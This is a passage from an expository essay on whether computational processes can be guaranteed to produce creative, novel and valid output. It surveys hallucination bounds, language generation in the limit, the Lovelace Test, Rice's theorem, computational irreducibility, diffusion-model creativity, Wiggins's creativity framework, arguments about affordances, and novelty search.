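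They make two assumptions. The first is that there are at most K facts, a tiny share of all statements. The second is that, given the training data, all the statements in U are equally likely to be facts. Then a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least

1 − K/|U|

If each unseen statement has the same probability q of being a fact, the expected number of unseen facts is q × |U|, which can't exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, and that statement is a hallucination with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9999%.

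This theorem counts any positive probability as hallucinating, however small, so Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the model's output that is hallucinated is at least

(share of output that is unseen) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

With the same numbers and δ = 1%, if 30% of the model's output is new, then at least 29.997% of it is hallucinated.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is very strong. It implies that, for a model trained on thousands of correct sums and no wrong ones, the unseen statement 2,417 + 1,305 = 3,722 is no more likely to be true than 2,417 + 1,305 = 3,723. The program that adds random 40-digit numbers produces almost only unseen statements, and all of them are true.

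Das and Srivastava can relax the assumption to let some unseen statements be up to r times as likely to be facts as the average one, but this weakens the bound. For a sum that the model can work out, r would have to be so large that the bound would guarantee nothing.

Das and Srivastava test the theorem on simple models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. These models choose each word based on the few words before it. A person and four language models judged whether the generated texts could be reviews, and the rate of failures closely followed the rate of new texts. But such models cannot reason about a text or check it, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same of current systems. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern models, and suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

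Other results support this suggestion. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a detector trained only on true statements typically can't learn to recognise false ones, but that it can for every countable list if it also sees false statements labelled as such. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues likewise show that a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list if it also sees examples of invalid strings. A proof checker can supply as many such labels as needed, but for open-ended tasks they have to come from people, who are slow and often disagree.

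The theorem's definition of a fact is another reason not to read it as a conflict between creativity and truth. Under this definition, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. If the source is everything people have written so far, any statement nobody has written before is a hallucination, including a correct new theorem. An output missing from the training sample can count as a fact only if the source contains it, so it is new to the model but not to the world.

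### Value, dates and cost

Like the program that adds random numbers, a generator can win the game without producing anything of value. In principle, though, the target could include value. Each candidate could be the set of stories that meet some standard of taste, and the list could include a set for every standard that a program can apply within a fixed time limit. If one of those standards matched a reader's taste and enough stories met it, a generator shown an endless supply of good stories would eventually write only good stories that it had not seen.

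This would guarantee creative output by that reader's standard, but the guarantee would be weak. The stories could all be minor variations on one plot, since validity does not require breadth. They might also already exist elsewhere, since the generator avoids only the strings it has seen. The target also stays fixed, whereas readers tire of a kind of story after enough copies.

Nobody would know when the algorithm would start producing only good stories, either. When Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes its last mistake can depend on both the target and the order of the examples. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) give a method for which the number of different examples needed depends only on the list of candidates and the target. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this just by looking up whether a given string belongs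 to a given candidate, even for lists of two. Because the target is unknown, a user of their method still can't work out how many examples it needs.

For a finite list of candidate languages, a fixed number of examples is enough, whichever candidate is the target. If two candidates have exactly 1,000 strings in common, an adversary can reveal those 1,000 first, and no new string will be valid for both. The generator therefore needs at least 1,001 examples before it can be sure of a valid answer. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, give an upper bound on the number needed. For three regular languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a machine with ten internal states, the bound is 2^(10^3), or about 10^301 examples. They also prove that for some families of regular languages, the number needed grows almost as fast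 as the bound.

For context-free languages, a richer class that includes the correctly nested brackets of programming code, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples, even for lists of two languages. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any computer program into two grammars that have exactly 2^t strings in common if the program stops after t steps. A sufficient number of examples would therefore set an upper limit on how long the program could run before stopping. An algorithm that calculated this number could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that.

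These are worst cases, in which the languages are built to be difficult and an adversary chooses the examples. Language models learn to write fluent text from far fewer examples.

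## Predicting an output from the process that makes it

The algorithms in the generation game come with proofs because mathematicians designed them to have a particular property. Someone who wants to know whether an existing system will be creative instead starts with the program or trained network and has to work out what its outputs will be like. According to Premise 3, inspecting the process does not in general reveal this. The premise is true but weaker than it sounds, because people can often predict a property of an output without being able to predict the output itself.

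### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If this is true of all computers, anything creative in a program's output is the programmer's work.

Turing (1950) replied that machines often took him by surprise, usually because he had hurriedly worked out what to expect and got it wrong. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication still has to calculate the product of two 40-digit numbers. Turing had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict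 the next one.

That program shows how easily a machine can surprise people. People who had read its code could have predicted every reply, and nobody would call the replies creative. Turing expected his critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the creative act was in his own mind and the machine deserved no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book also takes a creative act in one's own mind.

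Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned the objection into a test. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates it, an artificial agent passes if

- it produces some output,
- the output comes from processes the agent can repeat, not from a hardware fault, and
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

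The third condition makes the result depend on how well the designers understand the program. Suppose two companies build identical programs that write the same sonnet, but only one company's engineers can trace how the program wrote it. That company's program fails the test, and the other company's program passes.

Large neural networks make this problem worse, because their developers usually can't explain individual outputs, good or bad. In a 2020 Mind Matters interview, *Thinking Machines?*, Selmer Bringsjord acknowledged that the test needed updating because of deep learning. He suggested replacing the designer with an ideal observer who fully understands everything that went into the system. But such an observer could follow a program step by step and account for every letter of the sonnet. Riedl reports a similar criticism of the original test, that no agent can pass it because anyone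 able to build the agent could explain its output, given enough time. A defender could reply that a list of a trillion multiplications doesn't explain why a sonnet is good. The test would then need to define explanation, which is about as hard as defining creativity.

In the second part of the interview, Mind Matters asked Bringsjord about AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that went against all convention. Bringsjord did not count the move as creative, because perfect play in Go is easy to define and a simple search would find it, given enough time. A good novel would impress him more, since nobody has an algorithm for writing one. This standard excludes too much, because even a proof of a famous conjecture would not count as creative, since enumeration would eventually find any formal proof.

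In Riedl's own version of the test, nobody has to explain how the output was produced. A human evaluator asks for a story, painting or other work that meets a list of constraints, and a referee confirms that an average person could produce one. One of his examples is a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The work passes if it meets the constraints, even if it isn't good.

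### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem is the formal result behind premise 3. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

The proof shows how a checker for the property could be used to solve a problem that Turing had already proved unsolvable. For example, suppose somebody has a checker that always correctly determines whether a program will eventually print a limerick.

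1. Choose any program A. The question is whether A ever stops.
2. Write a program B that runs A with its output hidden and, if A stops, prints a limerick.
3. B prints a limerick if and only if A stops.
4. The checker's verdict on B therefore settles whether A stops. This works for every A, but no algorithm can decide that for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The same construction works for other non-trivial properties if B finishes by running some program that has the property. (If a program that runs forever and prints nothing already has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.)

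The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible, and people can still analyse particular programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print a certain limerick will print a limerick. Programmers can also write a program and a proof about it together, and choose a design that makes the proof easy.

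The proof also relies on programs that might run forever. A language model with a limit on the length of its replies always stops. Anybody with the model can run it on a given prompt and sequence of random numbers to find out whether it replies with a limerick. Given enough time, they could try every possible prompt of 100 characters. So Rice's theorem does not apply to such a model, and the difficulty is the time it takes to check.

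### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if there is no shortcut for predicting its later states. Finding its state after a million steps takes about as much computation as running all million steps.

Wolfram's best-known examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, and a rule that gives every cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. Two steps move the whole pattern two places to the right, so 48 steps move it 48 places, and there is no need to work out the steps in between.

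Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 or if at least one of the other two cells is 1, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0001000 |
| 1 | 0011100 |
| 2 | 0110010 |
| 3 | 1101111 |

Rule 30's pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut for predicting it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. This fits the conjecture, but the failure of one kind of model doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. The time hierarchy theorem does prove that some other problems, which a computer can solve in about n³ steps for an input of length n, cannot be solved in only n² steps.

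Some facts about rule 30 are easy to predict even without a shortcut for computing individual cells. Each step adds one cell to each end of the pattern, and both new cells are always 1. After a million steps, the pattern is 2,000,001 cells wide and has a 1 at each end, though computing the cells in the middle could take an enormous amount of work. Similarly, if a creative program is irreducible, running it may be the fastest way to find out what it will write, but someone might still prove in advance that whatever it writes will have a certain property.

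### Undecidability and open-ended evolution

A theorem in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) connects unpredictability with endless novelty more directly. The paper studies systems that keep becoming more complex as they adapt to an environment. It defines the main terms as follows.

- The system is a program that calculates a state M_t for each time t. The environment E can change over time too.
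- The system is adapted at time t if some program of at most ε bits can turn M_t into a description of the environment at that time. They assume that this happens infinitely often.
- The system shows open-ended evolution if, after any time t, it eventually reaches a state more complex than M_t.

A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on shows open-ended evolution if complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the state. To exclude such trivial cases, the definition of strong open-ended evolution adds that complexity must never fall back far. For any times i < j in the sequence,

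C(M_i) ≤ C(M_j) + γ(j)

where C is the measure of complexity and γ is an allowance for drops, which must grow more slowly than the complexity itself. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also choose measures on which random strings score low. One of these is sophistication. It splits a short description of an object into a program that captures the object's regularities and the remaining random data, and counts only the length of the program.

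They prove that if a system shows strong open-ended evolution by these measures, no algorithm can calculate the sequence of times at which the system is adapted. Any given algorithm can find only finitely many of those times.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program could calculate the i-th adapted time for every i. That program and the number i would together describe the time completely. They would also describe the system's state at that time, because running the system until then produces the state. The program has a fixed length, so when i has no pattern of its own, all the structure in this description comes from the program, and the sophistication of the state barely grows. This happens for infinitely many values of i, so complexity keeps falling back to a low level, which the definition forbids.

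The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of states, so it doesn't apply to a computer with finite memory that runs deterministically without new input. With n bits of memory, the computer has at most 2^n states and must eventually repeat itself. An algorithm could in principle run it until then and list every adapted time, although with a billion bits of memory, the repetition might not come before the end of the universe.

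No computer could run the example of strong open-ended evolution that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give. It adapts Gregory Chaitin's mathematical model of evolution and depends on the busy beaver function, which grows too fast for any algorithm to calculate. If the system and the environment were both computable, an observer could try every program of up to ε bits on every state and list the adapted times as they turned up. By the theorem, no algorithm can list infinitely many of them, so it seems that no computable system in a computable environment can meet the definition, which would explain why the example is uncomputable. On this reading, the theorem limits how steadily a computer's states can grow in complexity, but it is not evidence that real creative systems are undecidable.

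### Predicting the win but not the moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could have played at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were not that good at chess, so they could not have predicted its moves, but they still had good reason to expect it to win. Being unsure of a system's actions but confident of the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself.

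A spectator can be confident about the outcome of a chess game because she knows how a player chooses moves, even if she can't predict the moves themselves. Suppose she has no idea what Deep Blue will do next and gives each of its 20 legal moves a 5% chance. She would give the same forecast for a program that picks one of the 20 at random. Yet she would expect Deep Blue to beat Kasparov and the random program to lose badly, because she knows Deep Blue chooses moves according to how much they help it win.

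Somebody could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by working through the program with pencil and paper, as a reader of the Arbital page objects. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one a minute would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its calculations. Vingean uncertainty, like Turing's point about surprise, is about people with limited time.

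The programmers' confidence was not a guarantee, since Deep Blue lost its 1996 match to Kasparov and one game of the 1997 match. Unpredictability also does not show that a program is good at its task. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a program less capable than people overall can still surprise them by searching a part of the space that they find difficult. Conversely, even a perfect player may make no surprising moves in a game as small as noughts and crosses.

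### Approving a system without knowing its solutions

To approve a system, people need to predict properties of its outputs, not the outputs themselves. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what went on inside it but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A mathematician who buys a theorem-proving program doesn't know which proofs it will find, but she can be sure that every proof she receives will be valid if a reliable checker examines each one first.

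A filter can also ensure some kinds of novelty by comparing each theorem with a database of known ones and rejecting any match. It can guarantee that every released theorem is valid and missing from the database, but it can't guarantee that the program will ever release one, because it can only reject candidates. A guarantee of creative output also requires a proof that the generator will propose an acceptable candidate in the time available. Such a proof can be possible even when nobody can foresee the candidate, as enumeration shows.

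Where no checker exists, people may have to try a solution to find out whether it works. Arbital gives the example of showing a drawing of an air conditioner to somebody in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. They would not recognise it as a good idea, because they lack the physics to understand it, but they could switch on a working machine and feel the room get colder. A trial is a reasonable way to approve an air conditioner, but a poor way to approve a new drug or a change to the power grid, where a failure could hurt people. It also tests only the properties somebody thought to check, and the householder would have no reason to check whether the coolant was poisonous.

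### A formula for new images

Diffusion models learn to reverse the gradual addition of random noise to pictures. They generate a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) found a formula that closely predicts the individual images some of these models produce.

A model that met its training goal perfectly would never produce anything new. At each step, it would calculate how likely the noisy image was to have come from each training picture, and move the image towards the most likely one. That picture would then be even more likely at the next step, and the image would eventually become an exact copy of it. So real models must produce new images because they don't meet the goal perfectly.

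Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two features of convolutional networks. The network calculates the change to each pixel from a small window around it, and it does the same calculation everywhere in the image. They then worked out the best that any model could do under these two restrictions. At each step, the formula pulls the pixel at position x by

Σ_p W(p) × (a × p₀ − φ(x)) / (1 − a²)

The sum covers every window-sized patch p in the training pictures. The central pixel of the patch is p₀, and φ(x) is the current value of the pixel at x. The number a rises from 0 for pure static towards 1 for a finished image. The weight W(p) is larger the more closely the patch, scaled by a, matches the window around x.

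Different parts of the image can therefore move towards patches from different training pictures. The result is a mosaic, an example of what Boden calls combining. In the simplest case, there are two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and each window is three pixels by three. A perfectly trained model could produce only those two pictures, but the formula can produce any black and white image in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. For example, it can produce an image that is half black and half white, but not one with a single black pixel on a white background.

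To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same static to the formula and the trained networks, then compared 100 pairs of the resulting images in each set-up. The table gives the median r², which measures how closely two images match pixel by pixel, with 1 being a perfect match. The last column compares the networks with a model that can only copy its training pictures. The first four rows are for a simple convolutional network called a ResNet.

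| Images | Match with the formula | Match with the copying model |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Animals and vehicles, network with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The formula even predicts mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late stages, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

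The match is much weaker for the network in the last row, which has attention layers that let distant parts of the image influence each other. Where the formula predicts a mosaic, that network often produces a recognisable object, and no formula yet explains how. Many of the more powerful image generators use attention. Kamb and Ganguli also had to measure how the window size changes in each trained network, because their theory does not predict it. They tested only small images, about 32 pixels across.

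Within these limits, the result disproves the idea that nobody can predict new outputs from the process that makes them. It also creates a problem for the Lovelace Test, because an image that passed when nobody could explain it would fail once Kamb and Ganguli published their formula, even though the image itself had not changed. But the formula does not predict whether an image is any good, so somebody still has to look at it to find out whether it shows a coat or a three-armed shirt.

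### Whether computation creates information

Information theory seems to support Lovelace's objection. The code and the input completely fix what a deterministic program will produce, so it may seem that the output can't contain anything new. Two standard inequalities express this:

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Shannon entropy, H, is roughly the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process X. Applying a fixed function f to the outcome cannot increase the entropy. Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest description of an object. The complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the input plus that of the program, plus a constant c.

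Finzi and colleagues point out that by these measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules and the training algorithm fit into a short program, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about how to play well. Both measures leave out this information because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could repeat the training. For an observer with limited computing power, having the short program is very different from having the trained network.

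Finzi and colleagues therefore define information for an observer with a time limit T. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible data X within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the "epiplexity" of the data, the structure this observer can learn from it. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer.

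Computation can make data look more random to an observer with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of k bits into n bits that no efficient test can tell apart from true randomness. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, this raises the entropy by almost n − k bits. Stretching 256 bits into a million would therefore add nearly a million bits of apparent randomness, while the Shannon entropy would stay at 256 bits or less. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

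Apparent randomness is not much use as a source of ideas, and these generators create almost no epiplexity. Rule 30 behaved the same way in the experiment with cellular automata. Rule 15 produced little of either kind of information, but rule 54 produced both. Rule 54 creates small moving patterns that collide in regular ways, and the language models kept improving as they learned more of these regularities. In a follow-up experiment with this rule, a model with enough computing power to work through the intermediate rows suddenly overtook one that predicted the final row directly. The measured epiplexity then fell sharply, probably because the model had learned the short rule itself. The moving patterns are worth learning only for an observer that lacks the computing power to run every step.

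A model may also need abilities that the process behind its data never used. In an example that Finzi and colleagues borrow from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer and then invent the clues, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on sequences of eight symbols, generated by a program that used a table to look up the probability of each symbol following another. When they hid part of the table, the language models learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, which the program never had to do. This undermines the argument that a model trained on human writing can learn only the methods its authors used.

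The evidence that computation creates structure is mostly experimental, since the theorem about pseudorandom generators covers only apparent randomness. More structure also doesn't necessarily mean more value. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the other with the final position first. The position-first format had higher epiplexity, because the models had to work backwards from the position to the moves. Models trained on it were much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

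## Creating outside a fixed set of options

Each method so far has worked within a set of candidates fixed in advance, such as the texts of 100 characters or a numbered list of languages. Boden's third kind of creativity, transformation, changes the set itself. If creators can do this, a proof about a fixed search space may not cover the outputs people value most.

### Wiggins's framework

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, made Boden's idea more exact. He starts with a universe U that contains every possible concept, finished or unfinished, down to the empty concept that corresponds to a blank page. Three sets of rules then describe a creator:

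- R determines which members of U belong to the accepted space, which he calls C. For someone harmonising hymn tunes in the style of Bach, R is the rules of that style.
- T is the creator's technique, the rules for getting from one set of concepts to the next.
- E determines which concepts are valuable.

Boden had not distinguished R from T. An expert organist who can harmonise a tune at first sight and a student who struggles to do it follow the same rules (R) but use different techniques (T). The rules of a style may therefore allow a piece that a particular composer's technique will never produce.

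A creator can transform either set of rules. Wiggins's example of changing R is August Kekulé's structure for benzene. Chemists had allowed carbon atoms to form chains, and Kekulé allowed them to form rings. The standard of value stayed the same, since chemists still asked whether the structure explained their data.

The whole numbers from 1 to 20 can serve as a small universe. Suppose R allows only even numbers, E rates only multiples of 3 as valuable, and every search starts at 2.

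| Technique (T) | Numbers reached | Valuable numbers found |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| Add 2 | all the even numbers | 6, 12, 18 |
| Add 3 | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20 | none |
| Add 1 | everything from 2 to 20 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 |

Doubling fails to find the valuable numbers in the space, a failure Wiggins calls generative uninspiration. Adding 3 or adding 1 leads outside the accepted space, which he calls aberration. The aberration is pointless when adding 3, because the odd numbers it reaches (5, 11 and 17) are not valuable. Adding 1 is productive because it reaches 3, 9 and 15, which are valuable, and a creator who finds them has a reason to change R to admit them. If E valued only multiples of 21, changing R or T would not help, because the universe contains none.

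In *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) follow Wiggins in calling a transformation valued if, with E held fixed, it adds at least one valuable concept to the space or to what the creator can reach. They count only valued transformations as creative, so switching from doubling to adding 2 qualifies, but switching to adding 3 does not.

Wiggins disagrees with Boden's view that transformation is generally more significant than exploration. Changing the rules might admit a single unremarkable concept, while searching under the old rules might find something that nobody else's technique could reach.

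### The case of non-Euclidean geometry

In its modern form, Euclid's parallel postulate holds that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets it. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) uses the change to this postulate as an example of transformation. Hyperbolic geometry allows at least two such lines and elliptic geometry allows none. This changes other rules too, such as the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, where great circles act as lines and always meet, a triangle can run from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole. Its three right angles add up to 270 degrees.

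Schapiro and colleagues represent a science as a network in which each rule points to the rules it depends on. They measure a rule's potential to transform the science by counting the rules that depend on it, and prove that an axiom always has the highest count. If a rule depends on a more basic one, everything that depends on the first rule also depends on the more basic one. The more basic rule has a higher count because the first rule depends on it too. This identifies where the biggest changes can start, but it doesn't help anyone choose a good change.

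The history fits Wiggins's framework only in part. In 1733 Giovanni Saccheri assumed the parallel postulate was false and derived many theorems, hoping to reach a contradiction. He rejected the results as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. About a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky derived similar theorems and accepted them as a new geometry. Saccheri's technique had already taken him outside the accepted space, but he thought the results were worthless.

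So the standard of value probably changed along with the axioms. In 1830, a mathematician looking for any consistent theory had more reason to value hyperbolic geometry than one who wanted a true description of physical space. Wiggins leaves it to future work to explain how new ideas change E. Until somebody does, any guarantee has to be based on a fixed standard, and under Saccheri's, hyperbolic geometry would have counted as a failure despite being a major mathematical discovery.

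### Transformation as a larger search

One objection to the distinction between exploration and transformation is that every transformation is ordinary search in a larger space, since anything a change of rules adds to C was already in U. Wiggins considers calling everything exploration. He keeps the two separate, but he also shows that changing the rules is itself a search through sets of rules. A computer can do this search by listing every finite set of axioms in a formal language one by one, and it would eventually reach the axioms of hyperbolic geometry.

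The distinction between exploration and transformation also depends on when the exploration is taken to begin. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) treats transformation as a change of hypothesis during exploration, and points out that only a fixed starting point separates it from exploration by someone who prepared well. If a student learns about curved spaces before she begins, for example, her work with them counts only as exploration.

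The objection is right that computers can transform a space in principle, but doing so requires a much larger search. The universe of 20 numbers has 2^20, or about a million, subsets, any of which could be the accepted space. The texts of 100 characters have about 2^(10^143) subsets. A program could search only the sets of rules that fit into 100 bits, of which there are about 10^30, but it would miss any idea that takes more than 100 bits to state.

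Judging a set of rules also requires a search, because the value of the rules depends on what one can find by following them. If a program must examine a million candidates to judge one set of rules, it must examine 10^15 candidates to compare a billion sets.

When a search technique finds nothing valuable, Wiggins suggests choosing a valuable concept in the space and adapting the technique to reach it. But he sees no clear way to choose that concept automatically, except at random or by consulting an oracle, which could be a human user or a systematic search of the space.

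### The uses of an engine block

The larger-space objection assumes that all possibilities exist in advance and that a program could describe them. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) deny this in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Their argument concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities and obstacles an environment presents to a creature with goals. Stairs let a person climb, for example, and a locked door keeps them out. The argument has five steps.

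1. A general intelligence has to find new affordances. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block can be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts.
3. The uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper does not reveal that its corners break coconuts.
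4. An algorithm works by deduction from an ontology, a fixed stock of objects, properties and relations that its designers supply, explicitly or not.
5. An algorithm therefore cannot find uses that its ontology does not already imply.

They conclude that AGI is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They compare a program's world to a box of Lego bricks, which fit together in a huge number of ways. But a child with sticky tape and a knife can do things with the bricks that no list of those combinations includes. In *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), Kauffman and Roli go further, arguing that set theory cannot describe affordances at all.

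According to Roli and colleagues, a robot with a body would face the same problem. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. It might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to treat this as progress. The robot may have to combine several such discoveries to crack the coconut, and until then it would have no rising score to guide it.

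Step 5 is the weakest, because a fixed stock of basic parts can form far more combinations than its designers foresaw. The sentence "Crack the coconut on a corner of the engine block", padded with spaces, is one of the 10^143 possible texts of 100 characters, though nobody who chose the alphabet had it in mind. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could find this use for an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. These are general facts about materials, so a program that has them can apply them to objects and problems its designers never considered.

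Programs can also learn such facts. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, an online discussion of the argument, one reader objects that a learning system needs no list of uses. *CreativityBench* (2026) relies on this ability. It prompts a language model to write six uses for one part of an object, one for normal life and five for different levels of emergency, and to describe when each would fail. Some of these uses may come from the training text, but nobody had to list them for the model first.

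Roli and colleagues anticipated the point about learning and replied that designers still choose the variables and the score that training maximises, so the program has no goals of its own. This fairly describes most training, but a program can still find an unforeseen solution to a problem that somebody else chose.

#### Deutsch's universality argument

Ten years earlier, Deutsch had argued that a computer can emulate any physical object, which conflicts directly with their conclusion. If he is right, some program could emulate a crow that bends a wire into a hook, and the emulated crow would bend the emulated wire.

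Roli and colleagues accept that organisms are natural physical systems, which leaves them two possible replies to the example of the emulated crow. They could argue that the physics of living things is uncomputable, but they give no physical evidence for this. Or they could say that the emulated crow only imitates agency. They acknowledge that a good imitation might be indistinguishable from real agency, but answer that their account of agency explains more about organisms than one based on inputs and outputs. This defence doesn't help with creative output, because a working hook is just as useful whether or not its designer truly wanted anything.

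*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes Deutsch as saying that universality was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation. The proof shows that a suitable program exists, but it doesn't supply the program or make it practical to run. It also doesn't guarantee creativity, since a perfect emulation of a novelist would be as likely to get stuck on her second book as the novelist herself.

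*Are Minds Computable?* (2011), a reply to an earlier argument by Kauffman, takes a position between the two. It accepts that standard Turing machines cannot fully model minds, and attributes this to interaction. If a machine receives input from the world while it runs, nobody can define its output beforehand, because nobody knows the input yet. But this does not show that minds are uncomputable.

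#### Algorithms with an unforeseeable future

Kauffman calls a process unprestatable if nobody can state in advance which variables will be needed to describe its future. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, Palessandro (2026) tests this idea on a simple model with one visible bit and an endless row of numbered hidden bits. At each step, a controller may copy a hidden bit into the visible one. Anyone predicting the visible bit over the next few steps needs to know only the hidden bits that the controller is about to copy.

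In one version, the controller copies the hidden bits in order, so every bit will matter at a predictable time. In the other, the controller runs a universal computation, and whether a hidden bit ever matters depends on whether a corresponding program stops, which no algorithm can decide for every bit. Yet the list of variables that could matter is complete from the start, and anyone can find out which ones matter at a given time by running the controller until then.

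This weakens the link between unprestatability and life, because the controller in the second version is itself an algorithm. Even if nobody can state the future uses of objects in advance, a computer might still be able to do what creatures do when they find those uses.

Palessandro also proves that neither form of unprestatability can occur in a finite, deterministic system whose rules somebody can fully specify. Finitely many states can be grouped in only finitely many ways (15 for four states, 115,975 for ten), so a complete list of possible descriptions exists. The system must also eventually repeat itself. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, maintain that language models are to some extent unpredictable but not unprestatable. In Palessandro's strict sense, a language model that runs deterministically on a finite computer is not unprestatable, but neither is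 a bacterium if it has finitely many states and follows computable, deterministic laws. A finite system can still be far too large for anyone to list its possibilities in practice.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* also argues that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms pick out what is relevant. Whether or not that is right, the argument about affordances makes a strong guarantee harder to state, because nobody has exactly described all the situations in which someone might need to improvise.

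### Searching for novelty instead of a goal

Roli and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can produce truly open-ended evolution. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, had argued that such an algorithm should be possible, though nobody had written one. They describe evolution on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years, from photosynthesis to human intelligence. The process that produced the brain may be much simpler to program than the brain itself.

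They think that a fixed objective is often the obstacle. An evolutionary algorithm that rewards speed will discard a stepping stone, such as an early form of wing, if it doesn't make the creature faster straight away. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, give YouTube as an example from business, because it began as a video dating site. Someone who set out to build the world's largest video library might not have started there. (The example shows only that an odd route can succeed, since most dating sites do not turn into YouTube.)

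Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's method, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. Generate a population of candidates, such as programs that control a robot.
2. Run each one and record its behaviour, such as the place where the robot stops.
3. Measure how far this behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones.
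4. Add the most unusual candidates to the archive.
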